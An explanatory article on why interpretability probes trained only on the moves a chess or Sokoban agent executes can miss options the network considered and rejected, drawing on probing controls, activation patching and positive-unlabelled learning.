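# Probes trained on an agent's executed moves, and the rejected alternatives they can miss

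## Probes, labels and the two agents studied

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a neural network's internal activity. For example, if a probe can tell from a language model's internal activity whether a word is a noun or a verb, then that activity carries information about parts of speech. The method became common in research on language, and *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews its uses and known weaknesses. Researchers have since applied it to agents, networks that choose one action after another in a game or other environment. In agents, researchers often probe for a plan, such as the move an agent will make two turns from now.

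A probe learns from labelled examples, so what it can detect depends on them. The obvious labels for an agent are the moves it made, but these leave out any moves it may have represented and then rejected while choosing. Whether a probe can still detect a rejected move depends on the network as well as the labels. The main test cases are an agent that plays chess and one that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

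### What a probe computes

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. Many networks keep a separate list for each part of the input. A language model has roughly one per word, and a board-game network may have one per square. Training determines what role these numbers play, and researchers have to work out that role afterwards.

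The simplest tool for doing so is a linear probe. Write $g$ for the activations at one position, a vector of $d$ numbers, and suppose the probe has to choose among several classes (noun, verb, adjective and so on). It has one weight vector $w_k$, also of length $d$, for each class $k$. Multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products gives a score for the class, known as a logit:

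$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

A softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{l_k}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}}$$

Training adjusts the probe's weight vectors to raise the probability of the correct label on each training example, while the network stays fixed. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on examples it has not seen. The class probabilities sum to one, so a higher probability for one class leaves less for the rest.

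A bilinear probe gives a pair of positions $i$ and $j$ the score $h_i^\top A h_j$, where $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the activations at those positions and $A$ is a learned matrix. Applying a softmax to the scores for every $i$, with $j$ fixed, gives a probability for each position in the input. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) used probes of this form to predict which word in a sentence another word depends on grammatically. In chess, the same form can link the square where a piece lands now to the square where a piece will land later.

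### Labels and controls

The researcher chooses the label, which is the answer the probe should give. Linguists worked out an annotation scheme for parts of speech long ago, but there is none for an agent's plans. One researcher may label a position with the agent's next move, another with the best move according to a chess engine, and both can train a probe on the same activations. The training procedure does not check whether the network uses the labelled category.

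High accuracy therefore shows only that the label can be predicted from the activations. The probe may have learned the task itself, since, as Hewitt and Liang point out, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough training data can learn any task from activations that preserve all the information in the input. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, also notes that probing can identify information that a network encodes without necessarily using it for its final choice of move. Low accuracy is ambiguous too, because a linear probe will miss information that no weighted sum of the activations can extract.

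Several controls help test whether the probe is computing the label itself instead of reading it from what the network learned. The random-network baseline is the score of the same probe trained on a copy of the network that still has its random starting weights. The copy's activations contain information about the input in scrambled form, so the baseline indicates how well the probe can predict the label without anything the network learned. A related control trains the probe directly on the raw input. If that probe scores nearly as well as the one trained on the network's activations, the label was easy to predict from the input and the activations add little.

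Hewitt and Liang added the control task. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. No fact about language predicts these tags, so a probe can get them right only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. In their experiments with ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe reached 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored about the same on the real task (97.3%) but reached 92.8% on the control task. Its selectivity was only 4.5, so its high score on parts of speech is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

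*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects to this design because random tags make the task unnatural. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in a control task it always has the same tag. The best possible model for such a task is therefore a pure memoriser. This disagreement is about how to measure the probe's own contribution. A probe can pass all of these controls even if the real labels leave out something the network represents, because none of the controls tests for that.

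### Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is a chess engine that combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations and spends more effort on the promising ones. The network has a policy output, which gives a probability for every legal move, and a value output, which estimates the result of the game. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the search and studied the policy network alone, which chooses a move after a single pass through the network. It still plays well without search. A bot that ran a slightly smaller Leela policy network, also without search, reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far beyond most amateurs.

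The network is a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. It treats each of the board's 64 squares as a token, as a language model treats a word. Each square therefore has its own vector of 768 activations at every layer, and 24 attention heads per layer move information between squares. The policy head, which produces the move probabilities, computes a logit for each pair of source and target squares. A move's logit depends only on the final activations at those two squares, so Jenner and colleagues had reason to look for information about future moves at the squares those moves involve.

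*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes the training target for Leela's policy in a position as the share of visits that the tree search gave to each possible move. If the search made 1,000 visits, with 700 to a knight move and 200 to a queen move, the target is 0.7 for the knight move and 0.2 for the queen move, even though the engine plays only the knight move. Training therefore puts some pressure on the network to represent good moves that the engine will not play.

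Most of the chess experiments use puzzles from Lichess, each of which has a single winning move in the starting position. Each puzzle comes with a principal variation, the best line of play for both sides. This line does not depend on what Leela plays. In an example from Jenner and colleagues, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate with a rook on h4. Researchers in this area count each side's turn as one move, so the rook move is the 3rd move of the variation.

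Jenner and colleagues built a bilinear probe that predicts the target square of the 3rd move. It pairs the activations on the target square of the 1st move with the activations on each of the 64 squares in turn. The probe reached 92% accuracy, against 15% for the random-network baseline.

### The Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, an agent walks around a grid with walls and pushes boxes onto target squares. It cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into the wrong corner may get stuck there permanently and make the level unsolvable. This makes the game a common test of planning.

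Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, introduced an agent for such games called Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. It is model-free. It learns from reward alone, and its designers gave it no explicit model of how the game responds to its actions and no search procedure. A ConvLSTM is a recurrent layer that carries a grid-shaped memory forward from step to step. The DRC agent stacks several of these layers and runs the whole stack several times, in passes called ticks, before each action.

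Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a DRC agent with three layers and three ticks per step in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Their boards are 8x8 with four boxes and four targets, and each layer's memory is also 8x8, with 32 numbers for every square. After training, the agent solved 97.3% of levels it had not seen before. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later examined a separately trained network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, with the same three layers and three ticks but on 10x10 boards. They point out that this gives the network nine layers of computation in sequence for every action. A plan therefore has time to change between the first tick and the agent's move.

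Bush and colleagues use two linear probes, each with 160 parameters (32 weights for each of five classes). For each square, the first probe predicts the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. It outputs UP, DOWN, LEFT or RIGHT, or NEVER if the agent pushes no box off the square for the rest of the episode. The second predicts the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square. Both probes read the memory after the last tick of a step, and the control probe reads the raw board instead.

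The labels come from the agent's own behaviour, so a researcher can assign them only after the episode ends, by marking each square with what happened there. Most squares are labelled NEVER, and a probe that always answered NEVER would have high accuracy without detecting any plans. Bush and colleagues therefore report the macro F1 score. F1 combines the share of a probe's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. The macro version averages F1 over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

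### Patching, log odds and the logit lens

A probe shows a correlation between activations and labels. To test whether the network uses an activation, researchers intervene on it, and in the chess work they usually do this by activation patching, the standard method. They run the network on a position and on a slightly altered version, perhaps with one pawn removed, chosen so that the best move changes. Then they rerun the original position, but replace one activation (say, the vector for h4 at layer 10) with its value from the altered run. If the output changes a lot, the activation held information that the network used.

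The usual measure of the shift is the change in a move's log odds, the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of all other moves:

$$\text{log odds} = \ln \frac{p}{1-p}$$

A drop of 1.88 in log odds, for instance, takes a move from 50% to 13%. Log odds are useful for moves that the network is unlikely to play. Falls from 50% to 46% and from 5% to 1% are both four percentage points, but in log odds the first is about 0.16 and the second about 1.65, because the unlikely move has lost most of its probability.

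The logit lens feeds the activations at an intermediate layer through the network's own output head, to show what the network would output if it stopped there. Leela rescales its activations after every layer in a way that interferes with the standard method, so Sandmann and colleagues adapted it. They set the contributions of all later layers to zero, kept the rescaling steps, and applied the policy head to the result. This gives a full ranking of moves at each depth, and they found puzzles in which the right move ranks first at an intermediate layer but not at the final one. The lens needs no labels or training, but it treats all activations as preferences about the immediate move, so it cannot directly show which move the network predicts two turns later.

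### One case with two moves

Suppose a box in a Sokoban level can reach a target by either of two routes. The agent can push it left (move A) or up (move B). For the first two ticks the network's memory represents both routes, and by the third the network has settled on the left one. The agent plays A, and the episode ends with the box on its target.

A researcher now builds a training set from the episode. The box's starting square gets the label LEFT. The squares along the upward route get NEVER because no box ever left them, and so does a square in the far corner of the board that played no part in either route. These are executed-only labels, taken solely from what the agent did, so the squares on the route the agent gave up get the same label as the corner.

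## What it means for an agent to have considered and rejected an option

Saying that the Sokoban agent considered the upward route makes a claim about the agent, beyond whether the route was legal or would have worked. These differences are easier to see in chess, where software can list the legal moves in a position and an engine can rate each one, regardless of what the network represents.

### Five things an option can be

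| Term | Meaning | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Available | The rules allow it | List the legal moves |
| Good | A strong engine rates it highly | Run the engine |
| Decodable | A probe can predict it from the activations | Train the probe and compare it with its baselines |
| Candidate | The network represents it as a possible course of action while computing its choice | Show that later computation uses the information to decide whether to take the option |
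| Compared | Its represented worth affects the choice | Change that worth and see whether the choice changes |

Moving a queen to a square where a pawn can take it for nothing is usually an available option but not a good one. An option can also be good without being decodable. For example, a quiet king move in an endgame may win only because of a line fifteen moves long. An engine with enough time finds the move, but a probe on the network's activations may decode it no better than the same probe on a random copy of the network.

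Suppose a white rook attacks a black pawn on a7. The network may compute that the pawn is under attack to evaluate how weak Black's position is, and a probe could then predict the capture from those activations. If nothing later in the network uses this information to decide whether to capture, the capture is not a candidate, even though a probe can decode it.

A network might represent a move without comparing it with the alternatives. Suppose Black has just taken a knight, and White can recapture or play a rook move. The activations represent both moves. If the later layers always rank the recapture first, the network will recapture even when the rook move gives checkmate, because the value of the rook move has no effect on the choice.

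An option can meet a later one of the five conditions without meeting all the earlier ones, since a terrible move can be a candidate. Sandmann and colleagues used the logit lens to follow one puzzle through Leela's layers. The top move was a greedy capture in the early layers, a check by layer 9 and a rook move at layer 12. These moves all lose, but the network eventually settled on the winning knight sacrifice.

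An agent has considered and rejected an option if the option was a candidate and the agent did not carry it out. "Rejected" often also suggests that the agent passed over the option because it looked worse. That stronger claim requires a comparison, but the agent need not have worked out both options fully. For example, a network might evaluate a promising line as failing, then fall back on a safe move without examining that move's consequences. The choice still depends on the value of the promising line.

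### Candidates held together and candidates held in turn

The two Sokoban routes are simultaneous candidates during the first two ticks, so a later step that can read both could compare them directly. Candidates can also be successive, with one replacing another during the computation. The network can then compare them only if it retains some information about the earlier one's value. If a later layer overwrites a capture with a check and retains no such information, the capture was a candidate but the network never compared it with the check.

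Leela's top move changes between layers, which looks like considering moves one after another. Two other measurements support the view that its ranking of moves changes a great deal with depth. Sandmann and colleagues found that the rankings at the middle layers had almost no correlation with the final ranking, and that the correlation rose sharply only in the last few layers. The entropy of the move probabilities, which measures how spread out they are, stayed roughly constant, whereas it would have fallen if the network had started with many moves and gradually narrowed them down.

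Leela can hold several candidate moves at the same layer while the top one changes. Cruz also reports evidence that Leela considers multiple move sequences instead of a single line. The depth a researcher probes matters, because a probe that reads only the last tick can miss a route that the agent dropped after the second tick.

### When activations represent an option

A candidate is something the network represents. Machine-learning researchers use "representation" for almost any internal activation, but philosophers of cognitive science use the word more strictly. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, draws three criteria from their work: the activations carry information about a property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the activations can misrepresent the property. Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory of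 representation, without claiming that they define it.

Probes test for information. Harding measures it as the mutual information between the property $Z$ and the activations $h$:

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

Here $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the property before looking at the activations, and $H(Z \mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected loss cannot be lower than $H(Z \mid h)$, so the activations carry at least $H(Z)$ minus that loss in information about the property. If $Z$ is one of four equally common moves, $H(Z)$ is 2 bits, and an expected loss of 0.5 bits means that the activations carry at least 1.5 bits about the move. This quantity is defined over a set of positions, so a claim that Leela represented a queen trade in one position depends on how the activations vary across many others.

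To test whether a network uses information in its activations, Harding proposes removing that information, leaving the rest of the activations' content alone, and seeing whether performance gets worse. Removing the information is difficult because nobody knows exactly how the later layers extract it, so the intervention has to work against every successful probe that could plausibly extract it the same way. Leaving the other content intact is also difficult, since deleting information about a queen trade on d5 might delete the fact that there is a queen on d5.

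Deleting a rejected option may leave the agent's move unchanged. A test based on performance would then detect no use of the option, and any effect would appear only in the log odds of the moves or in what the agent does when its preferred move is unavailable.

The ability to be wrong is a separate requirement because a representation of an option can be mistaken, while on some accounts information cannot be false. As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out, the philosopher Fred Dretske held that a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so. In the knight-sacrifice puzzle from Jenner and colleagues, suppose Black also has a bishop that can drop back to h6 and block the rook's check from h4. If the activations still lead the network to treat the rook move as checkmate, they misrepresent that move.

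A different chess network seems to do something similar. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a transformer that can output illegal moves. In one puzzle it chose a queen move that would have been checkmate, but the move was illegal because the queen was pinned and moving it exposed Black's king. The network made this sort of mistake in only 4 of 342 puzzles with a pinned piece. It probably treated the queen as free to move, though the experiment measured only its output.

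Later writers disagree about whether misrepresentation belongs on the list. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) keeps it, while Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, drops it. Harding includes it because it helps explain failures, just as correct representation helps explain successes. Yetman answers that two drivers can use the same accurate map of Toronto, and one will reliably reach the right place while the other, who lines up the compass backwards, will reliably reach the wrong one. The accuracy of a representation explains neither result without an account of how the system uses it.

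Yetman instead requires that the information enable robust behaviour related to the feature and that the state play a causal role in that behaviour. He also objects to tying representation to a single task, since a map of a city should help with any journey there. These requirements are useful for studying rejected moves. If some activations represent a queen trade, they should also affect the agent's behaviour in positions where the trade is the best move.

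The 2025 paper *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* points to theories that rely on structural correspondence, in which relations among activations mirror relations in the world. For a chess network, evidence of this kind might be a set of activations arranged like the branches of possible play.

A more general difficulty is that a researcher with enough freedom in translating between networks and algorithms could find an algorithm that lists and compares moves in a network that doesn't do this. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a proof by Sutter and colleagues that, under fairly weak conditions, a network can count as implementing any algorithm that solves its task if the translation between the two is allowed to be arbitrarily complicated.

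The paper responds that a good explanation should also predict behaviour on new inputs. This requirement can also help researchers identify errors. If a network misjudges one position, a more complicated algorithm that includes the mistake will describe the network perfectly, and nothing then counts as an error. To call the misjudgement an error, a researcher needs a reason to prefer the simpler algorithm despite its slightly worse fit. Better predictions on other inputs could provide that reason.

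### Had the option been better

A network could represent a queen trade and use that information somewhere, yet never play the trade however good it became. Showing that the network compares the trade with other moves also requires a test of counterfactual sensitivity, which is whether the same activations would have led the agent to choose the trade if it had been better.

Suppose the agent plays A and passes over B in position $x$. Let $x'$ be a nearly identical position in which B is clearly best, and let $r$ be the activations that supposedly represent B. The agent should play B in $x'$. It should also switch to B in $x$ when a researcher replaces $r$ with its value from $x'$. The second test is needed because some other part of the network might have caused the switch in $x'$. In the Sokoban level, the researcher could remove a wall to shorten the upward route, then copy only the activations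 that represent that route into the agent's run on the original level.

The alteration should improve B without making A worse, which is hard to arrange in chess because adding or removing one piece often affects both. A small improvement may also be too little to change the move. It is therefore better to track the gap between the two moves, which under a softmax equals the difference between their logits:

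$$\ln \frac{P(B)}{P(A)} = l_B - l_A$$

If B improves and this gap does not change, the network probably does not use B's value. If the gap narrows, and patching $r$ alone also narrows it, that is evidence that the network is comparing A and B, even if the agent still plays A.

### Second choices and moves with almost no probability

Suppose Leela's policy gives 70% to a knight move and 20% to a queen move. The queen move is available, and anyone can read it from the output. It is also compared with the knight move, but only in the sense that choosing the most probable move means taking the highest logit. Every move with a logit is compared in this way, and the comparison does not show that the network worked out what the queen move leads to.

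The 20% also doesn't directly measure how good the move is. The policy learns to predict how a tree search distributes its visits, and the search gives more visits to moves the policy already favours and to moves with good predicted results. A 20% share could mean that the queen move was nearly as good as the knight move, or that it was bad but took the search many visits to rule out. The policy and value outputs can also disagree. Sandmann and colleagues found that when the policy ranks a puzzle's solution first at an intermediate layer and then drops it, the value output still rates the position after the solution above the position after the chosen move in 97.0% of cases.

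A legal move with negligible probability is harder to classify. A chess position typically has around 30 legal moves, and the policy assigns each one a probability. If having a probability were enough to make a move a candidate, "candidate" would mean the same as "available". Even illegal moves would be candidates in the network that Mészáros and colleagues trained, because it assigns them probabilities too.

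A network may give a queen sacrifice a probability near zero because it represented the move in its middle layers, detected the flaw and lowered the move's probability. Or it may only have computed a final logit for the move. The output looks the same in both cases. If the logit lens shows the sacrifice ranking high at an earlier layer, that is some evidence for the first explanation. A stronger test is to remove the flaw from the position and check whether the activations involved now raise the move's probability.

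### Patterns that span several moves

The evidence that Leela looks ahead could also be explained by the network recognising a whole sequence of moves as one pattern. It might learn that a knight sacrifice on g6 tends to work when the enemy king is in the corner, the queen covers its escape square and a rook can reach the h-file. Over many games it would also learn the exceptions, such as when a bishop can return to h6.

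A network like this still needs information about whether the rook can use h4. Patching the activations on h4 would hurt its play, and a probe could find the rook move there, as in the experiments on Leela. Critics of the look-ahead interpretation conclude that these methods show the information is present, but not how the network computed it.

They think the real difference between looking ahead and recognising patterns is in how they generalise. Looking ahead is a general procedure that can find a checkmate no training game contained, whereas a pattern-recogniser has to learn each type of checkmate and its exceptions from examples. They propose a test in which a network learns both to choose moves and to judge whether a position leads to a forced checkmate. One type of checkmate is left out of the training data for the judgement but kept in the data for choosing moves. A network that looks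 ahead could follow its own moves to the end and still recognise that checkmate, but one that relies on patterns probably could not.

Defenders of look-ahead reply that the distinction between pattern recognition and an algorithm is a matter of degree. A network could learn the bishop's block only for a rook on h4, for any rook on the h-file, or for checks by rooks and bishops anywhere on the board. Each step makes the pattern more general, and there is no obvious point at which it becomes an algorithm. Defenders also point to attention heads in Leela that follow the way particular pieces move and seem to do the same job across many positions. Critics accept that such shared parts exist but doubt that the network can combine them to find a block it has never seen. They also argue that even if the scale is continuous, part of it is plainly pattern recognition, and a network in that part would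 produce the same experimental results.

Mészáros and colleagues ran relevant tests on a different network from Leela, one trained to imitate the engine Stockfish. They removed about 2.5 million positions from the training data, including all those in which a side had more pieces of one type than it starts with. The network fully solved 54.7% of puzzles of the removed kinds, compared with 58.8% of familiar ones. This is evidence against simple memorisation of positions. But a familiar tactic may still work with a third queen on the board, so the test does not show that the network can find a new tactic.

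Its play held up less well over whole games. In a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network came third at standard chess and fifth at Chess960, which shuffles the starting pieces. In Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, it came last against a version of the engine built for chess variants. The authors suggest that Stockfish searches the same way whatever the starting position. Their network carried over some of what it had learned, but was less reliable than explicit search.

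The pattern objection concerns one of the five notions, whether the later rook move is a candidate. Someone who raises it accepts that the move is available in the line, good and decodable, but questions whether the network represents it as something to play or only as a condition that makes the knight sacrifice work. Whether the network compares moves is a separate question, because the puzzles have a single winning line and the experiments trace only that line. A network that relies entirely on patterns could still compare immediate moves if one pattern favoured the knight sacrifice, another favoured a queen trade, and the stronger pattern decided the move.

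## Why executed-only labels teach a probe the choice and not the candidates

In the Sokoban level, the squares on the upward route get the label NEVER, and so does a far corner that the agent ignored. Training on such labels pushes the probe to predict what the agent does, which by definition excludes rejected candidates. Whether the probe can still reveal those candidates, rather than only the choice, also depends on how the network stores its options.

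### What the training rewards

Consider a probe that answers a yes-or-no question about one option, such as whether the agent will push the box up. It reads activations $h$ and outputs a probability $q$. The label $s$ is 1 if the agent executed the option and 0 if it did not. Researchers usually train such probes with the cross-entropy loss:

$$L = -s\ln q - (1-s)\ln(1-q)$$

If the agent executed the option, an output of 90% costs about 0.11 and an output of 10% costs about 2.30.

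Now take all the training examples with the same activations, and suppose the agent executed the option in a fraction $p$ of them. Their average loss is

$$-p\ln q - (1-p)\ln(1-q)$$

The derivative of the loss with respect to $q$ is $(q-p)/(q(1-q))$, which is zero only at $q=p$, so the loss is lowest when the output equals $P(\text{executed} \mid h)$. Similarly, for a softmax probe over several moves, the loss is lowest when the output for each move $m$ is $P(\text{executed}=m \mid h)$. A linear probe may not match these probabilities for every $h$, but training brings it closer to them.

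Rejected and ignored options both have $s=0$. If the probe gives each of them 30%, each adds about 0.36 to the loss, and lowering either output by the same amount reduces the loss equally. The loss doesn't depend on whether the agent considered an option. Training therefore favours separating executed options from all the others, but not separating rejected options from ignored ones.

Testing the probe on executed-only labels does not expose the problem. Suppose a test set contains ten options the agent executed, ten it considered but rejected, and many it never considered. A probe that marks only the ten executed options as positive has an F1 score of 1. A probe that marks all twenty considered options as positive scores 0.67, because half of its positives count as errors. A researcher who chose between them by score would discard the probe that detects candidates.

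A probe trained only on executed moves can still give rejected options a distinctive score as a side effect, depending on how closely their activations resemble those of executed options.

### Three ways a network could store its options

The cases below are simplified illustrations, not measurements of any network.

Suppose first that the network uses separate codes for considering and choosing. Each option then has two coordinates, (considered, chosen). An ignored option is at (0,0), a rejected one at (1,0) and an executed one at (1,1). A linear probe separates the executed option from the other two with a straight line. Many lines would work, but they differ in margin, the distance from the line to the nearest example. The rejected and executed options are 1 apart, so no margin can exceed 0.5. Only the line where the second coordinate equals 0.5 reaches that margin. A probe using this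 line gives the first coordinate zero weight, so the rejected and ignored options get the same score.

The diagonal line where the two coordinates add up to 1.5 also classifies all three options correctly. It would score the rejected option higher than the ignored one, but its margin is only 0.35.

The margin matters because of how gradient descent trains logistic regression, the method behind a yes-or-no linear probe. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that if a linear boundary can separate the training data perfectly, gradient descent without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) turns the weight vector towards the widest-margin direction from any starting point. In the example, the scores of the rejected and ignored options both keep falling as training continues, and any difference between them becomes negligible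 compared with their distance from the executed option's score.

This convergence is very slow. After $t$ steps, the error in direction shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\log t$, while the loss shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. A probe can therefore have a tiny loss and still be some way from the widest margin. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training as mostly the weights growing in size, with a slow rotation towards the widest-margin direction. Soudry and colleagues note that adaptive optimisers such as Adam can lead to a different direction, and that regularisation that stays in place generally does too.

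Regularisation makes a visible difference here. Take one example of each kind, and add 0.05 times the sum of the squared weights to the total loss, leaving the intercept free. Solving for the minimum gives these results:

| Option | (considered, chosen) | Widest-margin score | Probability with regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | (0,0) | −1 | 8% |
| Rejected | (1,0) | −1 | 18% |
| Executed | (1,1) | +1 | 74% |

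Every executed option is also a considered one, so the first coordinate carries some information about the label. Spreading the weight over both coordinates incurs a smaller penalty than putting it all on the second, and this raises the rejected option's score. Even so, 18% is a weak signal, and the ideal output for both unexecuted options is zero.

A network could instead use a single graded code, in which each option has a strength. Suppose ignored options have strength 0, rejected ones 0.6 and executed ones 1. The widest-margin threshold is 0.8, halfway between 0.6 and 1, so the probe classifies both ignored and rejected options as not executed. But its scores still distinguish the two. A suitable score for strength $x$ is $5x-4$, which gives −4 for the ignored option, −1 for the rejected one and +1 for the executed one, or probabilities of about 2%, 27% and 73%.

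Further training would enlarge the weights. If all the scores grew tenfold, both unexecuted options would have probabilities below 0.01% and would look alike on an ordinary plot, though their log odds would still differ, at −10 and −40.

A linear probe detects the rejected option here because its score can only rise or fall steadily with strength. A flexible probe could score almost zero at both 0 and 0.6, which would give it a lower training loss because no option with strength 0.6 was ever executed. The more accurate probe could therefore be worse at detecting the rejected option.

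Strengths in a real network would probably vary from one position to another. If the agent executes the strongest option, it will choose one with strength 0.6 when the alternatives are weak, but not when an alternative has strength 0.9. An ideal probe would therefore give an option at 0.6 a probability well above zero, even in positions where the agent rejects it. But an intermediate score doesn't prove that a move was a candidate, because the activations may partly resemble those of a chosen move for another reason. For example, the network may represent the attacked pawn on a7 only to evaluate Black's position.

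The third possibility is that the routes' strengths change over time. Suppose both Sokoban routes have strength 0.9 for the first two ticks, then the left route ends at 1 and the upward route at 0. A probe trained on the final tick has to separate 1 from 0, so its threshold is 0.5. Applied to the first tick, it gives a positive result for both routes, even though its labels recorded only choices. This works only if the network represents strength the same way at every tick.

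A researcher could also train a probe directly on the first tick, still with executed-only labels. Suppose the agent often holds two equally strong routes at that point and takes each half the time. The ideal output is then 50% for both and close to zero for ignored squares, because the agent has not yet chosen and both candidates help predict its choice.

With separate codes, a probe trained only on executed moves therefore cannot reveal a rejected candidate, except through side effects of regularisation or incomplete training. With a graded code, the probe's raw scores can reveal the candidate, but its yes-or-no answers cannot. With a code that changes over time, the probe cannot reveal the candidate at the last tick but may do so at earlier ones.

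### Unlabelled does not mean negative

Machine-learning researchers have studied a similar problem, learning from positive and unlabelled data. In *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Elkan and Noto (2008) wanted a classifier to find proteins missing from a database of over 4,000 that help carry signals across cell membranes. The only counterexamples a biologist could offer were all the proteins outside the database, and some of those belonged in it.

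Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning from positive and unlabeled data*, give a medical example with four patients. Two of them, aged 63 and 34, have diabetes, but only the older one has been diagnosed. The 34-year-old's record looks the same as those of the two healthy patients. An example can lack a label because it is negative, or because it is positive and the labelling process missed it. Treating every unlabelled example as negative is, in their words, the "most naive" assumption.

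Executed-only labels make that assumption about an agent's options. Candidates are the positives, and the agent labels one by executing it. The rejected candidates are like the undiagnosed patient. If the agent executes only options that it considered, then for any given activations

$$P(\text{executed}) = P(\text{considered}) \times P(\text{chosen} \mid \text{considered})$$

The condition could fail if an agent sometimes acts out of habit, without first representing the move as a possible action. The equation is still a good starting point, because it separates the quantity the probe learns (the left side) from the quantity the researcher wants (the first factor on the right).

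Elkan and Noto showed how to recover the probability that an example is positive when the labelled positives are a random sample of all positives. The second factor, the chance that a positive is labelled, is then a constant $c$, and dividing the classifier's output by $c$ gives the probability. In a simulation with 500 positives and 1,000 negatives, they labelled 20% of the positives and estimated $c$ from the trained classifier as 0.1928, close to the true 0.2.

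Under this assumption, the ranking is right even without the division, because dividing every output by the same number doesn't change their order. If an agent considered several options and picked one at random, with the same chance for every candidate, a probe trained only on executed moves would still rank options correctly by how likely they were to be candidates.

### When the ranking reverses

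Agents trained to win choose moves by value, so they are much more likely to play some candidates than others. Suppose a chess network's activations fall into two patterns, one for queen sacrifices and one for quiet rook moves. In 1,000 cases of the first pattern, the network considers the sacrifice 900 times and plays it 90 times. In 1,000 cases of the second, it considers the rook move only 200 times but plays it 180 times.

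| | Queen sacrifice | Rook move |
|---|---|---|
| P(considered) | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| P(chosen given considered) | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| P(executed) | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| P(executed) divided by the true average $c$, 0.245 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| P(executed) divided by the estimated $c$, 0.15 | 0.60 | 1.20 |

The ideal executed-only probe gives the rook move twice the score of the sacrifice, although the network is four and a half times as likely to consider the sacrifice. Dividing both scores by a constant $c$ keeps the same ratio, so it can't correct this error. Of the 1,100 candidates, 270 are executed, so the true average chance of execution is 0.245. Dividing by that gives 37% for the sacrifice and 73% for the rook move. Elkan and Noto's preferred way of estimating $c$ is to average the classifier's outputs over the labelled examples. Here that average is 0.15, and dividing by it gives the rook move a "probability"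 of 120%. A researcher can tell from an impossible value like this that the method's assumptions have failed, but not what the correct probabilities are.

The order can stay correct even when examples have different chances of being selected. Bekker and Davis discuss a case where the more clearly an example belongs to the positive class, the more likely it is to get a label, as when diseases with more symptoms are easier to diagnose. The ranking by observed labels then matches the true ranking. Kato, Teshima and Honda (2019), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with a Selection Bias*, proposed a method that recovers the order of the probabilities from a biased sample of labelled examples, under mild assumptions.

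For an agent, the order stays the same if the options it most reliably considers are also the ones it most often chooses after considering them. This is roughly true of the graded code. The order can reverse only if the agent regularly considers some moves but seldom chooses them, and chess has many such moves. For example, a capture may win a queen in most positions but fail in a particular one because of a single precise reply. The greedy capture that ranked first in Leela's early layers in the knight-sacrifice puzzle may have been such a move.

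### Correcting for selection by value

If a researcher knew each candidate's chance of being chosen, the correction would be simple. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, call the chance that a positive example gets a label its propensity score, written $e$. Each labelled example then stands for $1/e$ positives. With $e=0.1$, the 90 executed sacrifices stand for 900 considered ones, and with $e=0.9$, the 180 executed rook moves stand for 200. To train a classifier, they replace each labelled example with two copies, one labelled positive with weight $1/e$ and one labelled negative with weight $1-1/e$. This gives an unbiased estimate of the loss on the true classes.

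Finding $e$ is difficult. An execution rate of 0.09 could mean that the network considered the move 90% of the time and chose it in 10% of those cases, or that it considered the move 10% of the time and chose it in 90% of those cases. Bekker and colleagues point out that if any example can have any propensity, it is impossible to tell from the data whether an example is unlikely to be positive or unlikely to be labeled if it is positive. They therefore assume that the propensity depends on only some of the example's features. When those features take a limited number of values, a researcher can group examples with the same values and treat the propensity as constant within each group, although estimating that constant still requires further assumptions.

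If a chess agent chooses among candidate moves by value, a candidate's chance of being played depends on its rivals' values as well as its own, so grouping moves by an engine's evaluation does not fully account for that chance. A move that wins a rook is probably the choice when nothing else wins material, but probably not when another move wins a queen. A probe that reads one square may have no access to the rival's value. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) makes the general point that if labelling depends on variables missing from the data, modelling is impossible until those variables are available.

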